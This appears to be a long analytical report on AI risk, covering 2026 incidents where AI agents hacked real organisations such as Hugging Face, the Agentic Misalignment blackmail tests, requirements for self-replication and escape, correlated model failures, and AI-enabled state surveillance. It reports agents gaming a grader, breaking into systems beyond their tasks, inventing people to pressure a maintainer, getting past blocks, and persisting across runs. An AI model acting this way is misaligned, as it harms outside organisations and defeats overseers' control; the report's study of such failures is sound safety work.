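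This work would have done little against much of the autumn wave of attacks, because software developers can't patch a customer's default password. Repairing thousands of flaws will eventually make software safer, but until users install each published fix, tools like exploit_agent can use it to develop an attack on the flaw.

Many organisations respond too slowly to make use of a warning. The security software company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. An alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour, according to the researcher Florian Roth in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Roth recommends removing every service, account and connection that nobody needs, which would protect a company whatever model the attacker used.

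An AI agent would respond to an attack faster than a person, but a defender who shuts down the wrong machine harms his own organisation, whereas an attacker's mistakes usually do the attacker little harm. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, and expects automated defence to struggle to keep up unless organisations first work out which actions are safe to automate. Decoy files and accounts are an inexpensive way to detect attacking agents, because agents that hastily try everything tend to open them and legitimate users would not. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that consulted more than 800 security chiefs, warns that defenders will have to keep changing these decoys as attack frameworks improve.

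## Incidents and tests in which AI agents acted against instructions

The hackers of autumn 2026 told their agents what to attack, but in several other incidents that year, agents broke into real systems that nobody had asked them to access. Although none of these break-ins was a catastrophe, they are the best evidence on whether misbehaviour by existing models could cause one.

The risk from AI agents acting against instructions depends on three things. *Propensity* is how readily a model does what its operators don't want, *capability* is how much harm it could do if it tried, and *opportunity* is what it can reach through its accounts, tools and network connections. If capability were frozen, propensity would change mainly when somebody retrained a model or used it differently, but opportunity could grow every time a company connected an agent to another system.

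### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying records of what the agents did and wrote. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on Sol itself, so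 the incident is evidence about 2026-level models.

The apparent motive was a better test score. Each ExploitGym problem asks the agent to retrieve a secret by exploiting one particular flaw, but this is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the target programs. The agents soon found another way to work out the secrets. They believed that a grader would check how they had got them, so they looked for information about the grading. Hundreds of agents helped break into a company to get round this check, which OpenAI wasn't actually running. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed an interest in the grading, and that this was the main motive for about 60.

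More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. The agents were therefore very likely to break rules, at least under those conditions. But they were mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so their choices were largely not independent.

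According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests. OpenAI's own research systems also had an outage on 4 July and a serious compromise on 19 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

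The attack had mostly subsided before anyone is known to have intervened. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It then stopped the tests and, on 25 July, ended all use of the research model.

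OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them during this period.

The three independent investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The counts of messages and agents are probably sound, because the investigators could check them against stored data, but the classification of motives deserves less confidence.

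### Three organisations, a software project and a health portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises.

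The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real company, and continued. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of company data. This was the most serious damage Anthropic found.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then argued itself out of the idea. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials it then used.
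- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This describes most of the behaviour fairly, since Anthropic had told the models to break into something and misled them about where they were. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising a real company, although in some runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

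AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters off, took two. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a false statement about the network cannot explain what they did. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

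Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the problem properly. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and is unsure to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

An agent that broke into an Australian government website in June had been asked to research spending on medicine, whereas the agents described above had all been told to hack something. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site, which publishes statistics from the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it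 had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The Medicare case did little damage, but it is important for judging everyday risk because companies routinely give agents research tasks, and few would think to forbid hacking in the instructions. However, the agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

### How often agents do this

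The rates in these reviews differ widely. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and Claude breached a real organisation in six, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise the rate was one in 12 overall and nine in 43 with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 appears in both reviews, so the difference can't come from the models alone. AISI gave its agents open access to the internet and counted unsuccessful attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only breaches. A single rate of misbehaviour for a model would therefore mean little without a description of the model's task and what it could access.

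Even the lower rate could matter if agents became common, because a million runs like those Anthropic reviewed would produce about 43 breaches. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since most commercial tasks give an agent much less reason to hack than a hacking test does.

More cases have emerged since the summer. METR called for independent investigations after the Hugging Face breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The company was spending over $500,000 a day using AI to search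 its old records for more incidents.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

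The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. If the case goes to trial, the evidence may show how serious the unpublished incidents were, which can't be judged from the total alone.

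### A controlled test, and the objection to it

Nobody varied the conditions in these incidents, so they can't show what caused the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) varied them in tests where 16 models, mostly from 2025 and from several developers, managed email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail him.

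Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Further experiments found that either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction was enough alone to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When neither was present, in a version about leaking company secrets, the models almost never misbehaved. Direct instructions against harmful behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

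Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The emails contained one piece of compromising information and one obvious use for it, with a deadline and no promising alternative. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such case in real use. A 96% rate in a scenario built around blackmail is therefore almost no evidence of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

The results don't fit well with another possible explanation, that the models were playing along with what looked like fiction. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on the model's own remarks rather than conditions the researchers assigned.

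The incidents of 2026 answer part of the objection, because AISI's agent deceived real people without a script that pointed towards deception. But they give little support to the study's more dramatic idea, that models will resist being replaced. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances or end their runs, because other agents might learn something useful. Across the incidents, agents repeatedly broke rules to finish a task.

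### What a lasting loss of control would need

To escape human control permanently, a group of agents would have to keep running after their developer tried to stop them. They would need computers powerful enough to run the model, money or stolen accounts to pay for those computers, and copies in so many places that shutting one down would make little difference. They would then have to follow a plan for months while people hunted for them.

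None of the AI agents in the 2026 incidents came close to sustaining themselves independently of their developers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. Anthropic found no incident in which Claude copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, tried several ways to get the small amount of money this required, and failed. It then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, so the obstacle only delayed the attack.

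AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests skills needed for self-replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running. Given ten attempts per task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine of the 20 when AISI used the hardest version of each. It could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

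Success rates on separate tasks overstate an agent's chance of completing them all. An agent that passed each of four stages 80% of the time would pass all four only 41% of the time. But the models tested were from 2025, and later ones are much better at hacking and long tasks.

AI agents that can copy themselves would keep spreading only if each copy started more than one other, on average, before somebody removed it. Call this average R. If R is 0.8, a hundred copies produce 80 more, then 64, and the copying stops after a total of about 500. If R is 1.2, the same hundred copies lead to more than 600 in the tenth generation. Under a freeze, R could still rise as computing gets cheaper and people build better tools for agents, or fall as cloud companies get better at spotting stolen accounts. Nobody has measured R for any existing model, but models' failures to pass identity checks and set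 up lasting copies suggest that it was well below 1 in 2025.

AI agents can continue a project after the agents that began it have stopped running. During the Hugging Face attack, agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to newer ones. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, too, later agents discovered and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Developers therefore have to remove what an agent leaves behind as well as stop it.

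But the agents' cooperation lasted only days and often went badly. They duplicated work, drew confident conclusions from a few coincidences, and crashed some of their own runs. They also misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to trick the scorer. A group that makes such mistakes would have difficulty outwitting governments for a year.

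In 2025, Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, though not negligible. It rates the risk from misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 5.5, one of its newest models, as "low". If the words mean the same in both cases, the company thinks the risk has grown. These are a company's judgments about its own product, and they assume its monitoring and access limits, so they would not apply to a similar model running without those safeguards.

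### Whether people notice in time

The incidents show that AI agents can do real damage without being superhuman or wanting to cause harm, since a badly specified task and an internet connection were enough. They could also be read as reassuring, because people found the agents and shut them down before anything terrible happened. How reassuring that is depends on who noticed the agents and how soon.

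| Incident | Activity began | Who recognised it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic's three cases | April, for the earliest | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months, for the earliest |

AISI's case fits the reassuring reading best. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and an outsider had already rejected the malicious code. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on people's vigilance.

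In the Medicare case and Anthropic's three cases, nobody detected the agent while it was acting, and it stopped when the run ended. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, and Australia learned of its breach only from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox for security tips on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the email went unread for almost 36 hours and that it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an official investigation will examine why the government's systems missed the intrusion.

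Developers don't always stop an agent as soon as they detect it acting against instructions. According to California's complaint, an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. The delay did no known harm, but two hours could be far too long if an agent were connected to a power grid.

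Developers reply that these were tests with safeguards off. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a customer's chatbot, but such safeguards give no protection when users remove them from open-weight models or developers turn them off for further internal tests.

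Harm stayed small in most of these cases because the agents needed only a password, a file or a clue, and had no reason to continue once they had it or their run ended. Under a freeze, that would remain true of similar tasks. For this kind of misbehaviour to kill many people, someone would have to give an agent access to equipment that can kill, or a task that leads it there, and then fail to notice the misbehaviour before the damage was done. Existing models are prone to such shortcuts, but most have so far lacked the opportunity to take one that could cause this much harm.

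## Correlated failures: experiments and past outages

More than 90% of the agents already on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and most of them were copies of one model. Copies can just as easily make the same innocent mistake together. If hundreds of banks, hospitals and power companies relied on the same model, one fault could hit them all at once, even without any rule-breaking or attack. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault disables several systems because they share a component.

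### What AI systems have in common

Copies of a model have identical weights, so an input that confuses one will usually confuse the others, and customised versions inherit many of the same flaws. Rival companies' models have different weights, but their developers train them on much of the same text. Few companies can afford to build a leading model, so Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models.

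Separate models can also depend on the same suppliers. Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* reports that complaints about four leading chatbots rose in the same minute, and that the programming tool Cursor also failed because it relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The site speculates that the cause was a fault in shared cloud or network equipment.

An attacker who finds a message that tricks one copy of a model into ignoring its instructions can send it to every other copy. The developer of a closed model can respond by retraining the model or filtering the message. Copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable until each owner fixes or protects their own, and a capability freeze would not change this.

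### A better tool can give a worse result

*Algorithmic monoculture* is when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. This could make them all fail together in unusual conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

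In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms share. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranked highest among those still available.

Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A human evaluator puts the outstanding one first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When they miss him, they rank him far down the list. Two independent evaluators both miss him 25% of the time, so one of the firms hires him 75% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, he gets a job only 70% of the time, because a second look at the same ranking adds nothing. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. (These numbers are an illustration, not the paper's.)

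The same applies to safety checks. Two inspectors who each independently catch half of all dangerous faults catch 75% between them. If both switch to the same program, which catches 70% of faults, their combined rate falls to 70%.

The loss here is small and disappears if the program catches more than 75%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. So the theory gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from monoculture in ordinary conditions. But it shows that firms can have good reasons to give up independent checks, which matter most when something unusual happens.

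### How often models make the same mistake

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by comparing how models released in 2025 or earlier answered multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
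|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who share a misconception would also agree on them. But this doesn't easily explain all of the agreement. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

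Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A freeze would stop the best models from becoming more alike. But as prices fell, firms using weaker models would switch to the best ones, and their errors could become more correlated.

Shared errors also make the common practice of having one model check another less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

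In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent. Part of that difference is legitimate, since 20 good judges would also agree about a very weak applicant.

None of these tests involved agents running equipment. They also measure how similar two models' errors are when both fail, but a backup system's reliability depends on how often both fail at the same time.

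### What a shared cause does to backups

Reliability engineers often estimate that danger with the *beta-factor model*. Suppose each of n backup systems fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables all of them together. The chance that every backup fails is approximately

P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

If three backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million. If 10% of each backup's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, that chance rises a thousandfold, to about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, even though each backup is as reliable as before.

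| Backups | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more backups of the same kind soon stops helping. A fourth or fifth AI agent on the same model would barely protect against a flaw in that model, but a valve that an operator can turn by hand could help a lot. To estimate β for AI agents, someone would have to record how often agents doing the same critical job fail together. The agreement rates that Kim and colleagues found are not values of β.

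### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together because one passes its error to the next. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly at first, but fewer than 60% after eight rewrites. A loss of about 6% per rewrite would be easy to miss. Newer models would probably lose less than GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but they could still lose something at each step.

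Malicious instructions can spread faster. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which one doctored image made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to infect the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled each round, one infected agent could lead to a million in about 20 rounds. A real network would contain different models, filters and people who might notice, any of which could slow the spread.

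According to the report, developers test agents one at a time, but some failures appear only when agents interact. The report recommends using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually.

### Two failures of shared systems without modern AI

On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, an investment firm's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on an American share index. It set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. According to the official investigation, other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and American shares briefly lost around $1 trillion in value. The exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and shares regained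 most of their losses within about 20 minutes.

The CrowdStrike outage took much longer to repair. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers could no longer start, and somebody had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike took nearly a week to get 97% of its affected software running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

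A trading pause ended the Flash Crash because nothing was physically broken, and the stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator later cancelled the most absurd trades. CrowdStrike's customers had no similar way to stop and reverse their outage. An AI agent that only recommends trades would probably fail as the market did in the Flash Crash, but one with permission to change thousands of computers could cause a failure like CrowdStrike's.

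In a more recent case, a failure at a shared supplier, Google Cloud in London, disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, cites this example in a speech, *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*.

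### Outages in which AI played a part

The clearest allegation that an AI agent caused an outage concerns Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem on its own. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon instead blamed an employee's excessive access permissions. Both explanations could be true, because the permissions would have determined what the agent could delete. By Amazon's account, the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one part of China.

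The outages of November 2026 were far larger. Within about a week, Microsoft's email failed, American aviation authorities ordered the longest nationwide halt to flights since 11 September 2001, and customers of large banks had trouble reaching their money. An internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) also went down. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the disruptions set off panic-buying.

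Officials said the failures were not cyberattacks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that botched security patches had contributed to the bank and NSA outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models had found so many flaws that staff were rushing out fixes. Bank of America alone had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own employees with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos exposed.

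The companies' own explanations were more varied. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, the aviation authorities blamed a flood of traffic on old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told her that the outages had little in common and that such cascades have happened for decades. Users filed nearly 6 million problem reports in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year. However, the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

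AI therefore probably contributed indirectly to some of these failures, but none of these accounts describes an agent causing one. The episode also shows a risk of fast patching. Installing a fix within hours gives attackers less time, but a bad fix that reaches every machine within hours is itself a common-cause failure, as CrowdStrike's was. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes the volume of patches will peak and then fall as developers repair the underlying problems. A freeze would make that decline more likely.

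### Where agents work now

Finance has some of the best data on adoption. In a survey quoted in CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were using agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots. Common uses include fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes banks as more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. Trading firms have used older kinds of machine learning for years.

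Public examples from power, health and government mostly involve AI that assists staff. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, began working with Google on AI to process applications from new power plants. The hospital group Kaiser Permanente uses AI to draft notes of doctors' appointments, and the US Food and Drug Administration has given its staff a language model to read and summarise documents. An error in any of these systems could hurt somebody, but none controls a city's electricity supply. AI that assists with military targeting is more dangerous, because bad advice can kill people within minutes.

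Regulators warned about shared AI before agents were common. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among AI's main dangers to financial stability, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 it warned that shared models and data could make institutions herd together in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight reaches its limits*. Using AI to monitor AI is a weak safeguard if both systems make the same mistakes.

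In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system*. The FSB's non-binding recommendations also include limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions.

### From an outage to mass deaths

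Whether an outage kills many people depends first on whether staff can safely stop the affected service or run it by hand. Grounding aircraft is expensive but safe, and shops can take cash. A hospital can't pause its intensive care unit, and a city's water pumps need power whether or not their software is working. Manual control works only if enough trained people are available, and staff who rarely use it may lose the skill.

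How long an outage lasts matters even more. On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, for reasons unrelated to AI. Almost everyone had it back by the next morning, and press reports linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the outage. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, some people waited nearly a year for electricity. One study estimated that all the storm's effects together caused 2,975 excess deaths in the first five months, in a population of about 3.3 million. The same death rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths. That comparison is crude. The storm also destroyed homes and roads, but Puerto Rico received outside help, and much less would be available in a nationwide outage.

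Losing several services together makes an outage last longer. Engineers restarting a grid need working communications, but the backup batteries in phone masts often last only hours. Fuel deliveries depend on payments, roads and electric pumps. If repair crews also relied on AI agents that had failed for the same reason, they would have to work without them when the need was greatest.

For existing models to cause a catastrophe this way, companies would have to give similar agents control of essential equipment in many places, and one fault would have to get past the limits on all of them. The damage would also have to last for weeks. Damage from a software fault that leaves the equipment intact usually doesn't last that long, because people can disconnect the agent and restore an older version. The danger is greater if the agents can also delete backups or run transformers and pumps until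 they break, since replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. A freeze would give operators time to set physical limits that no software can override and to practise running their plants without AI, but it would not stop companies from giving agents that much access.

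## State surveillance, censorship and propaganda: what field studies show

A dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power may leave nobody able to end it. If existing models could keep such a government in place indefinitely, an outcome called lock-in, the harm could be permanent even without a war or a plague.

Repression takes a lot of labour, because somebody has to watch the population, decide which people and messages are dangerous, arrest the people and delete the messages. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Such people cost money, and they can refuse orders. On 9 October that year, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not stop them.

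Existing models can replace some of this labour cheaply. They already transcribe speech, match faces, translate, summarise posts and write reports well enough for security services to use them. They can't arrest people, and this limit could matter a great deal, because the East German government fell even though the Stasi knew plenty about its opponents.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

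Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020, along with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. One contract, in Heilongjiang Province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

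They first tested whether unrest led local police to buy more AI:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + controls

Here i is a prefecture, a large unit of local government, and t is a quarter. The term α accounts for nationwide changes over time, and γ accounts for lasting differences between prefectures. So β measures how a prefecture's purchases change after it has had more unrest than usual. β was about 0.20, measured in standard deviations. Based on the paper's averages, about 18 extra incidents were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with the 1.7 contracts a typical prefecture signed each quarter.

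A fast-growing city might have more protest and more police spending without one causing the other. The researchers therefore looked at changes in unrest caused by the weather, which has no obvious connection with police software. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain affects whether they also protest locally. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38, but the figure depended on how the data was randomly divided. Over 100 divisions, the median was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

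The second test was whether the equipment worked. Weather that usually stirs up unrest did so less in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no such difference, which suggests that policing was responsible rather than local wealth. Security agencies that bought more AI also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted their staff towards skilled desk jobs. This is the most direct evidence that AI lets a state carry out repression with fewer people.

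The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the effect may come from the cameras and the image-recognition software combined. The counts of unrest come from news reports, and if censorship tightened as surveillance grew, unrest might only have seemed to fall. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left news of local unrest alone, and they don't attribute China's political stability primarily to AI. Their results concern local incidents and the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the surveillance, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

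The paper also found that firms produced about 49% more software within two years of winning a contract that followed local unrest, and were more likely to start exporting. A freeze would stop the best systems from improving, but the exports could continue. Uganda used Huawei's facial recognition against dissent after anti-government protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

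### What language models have added

Police can use facial recognition to identify people in public places. Language models can go through what people write and say, which used to require large numbers of readers. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that the Chinese Communist Party is using such models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*, ASPI tested Chinese models with 200 images and found that they censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text. In the CIVICUS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), ASPI's Fergus Ryan calls the state's use of generative AI "informational gaslighting". The image test shows what the models withhold, but we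 can't infer from it how much this changes what Chinese citizens believe, since many of them know that their media are censored.

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 text samples, apparently meant for a language model that would flag sensitive posts for censors. The samples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, as well as discussion of Taiwan. Nobody established who had built the database. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for comparing the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request does not show that such a system was built.

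The report Anthropic published in September 2026 has cases that went much further:

| Operator | What Claude did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence office | Wrote dossiers on clergy, believers and exiles | Thousands of investigations a month |
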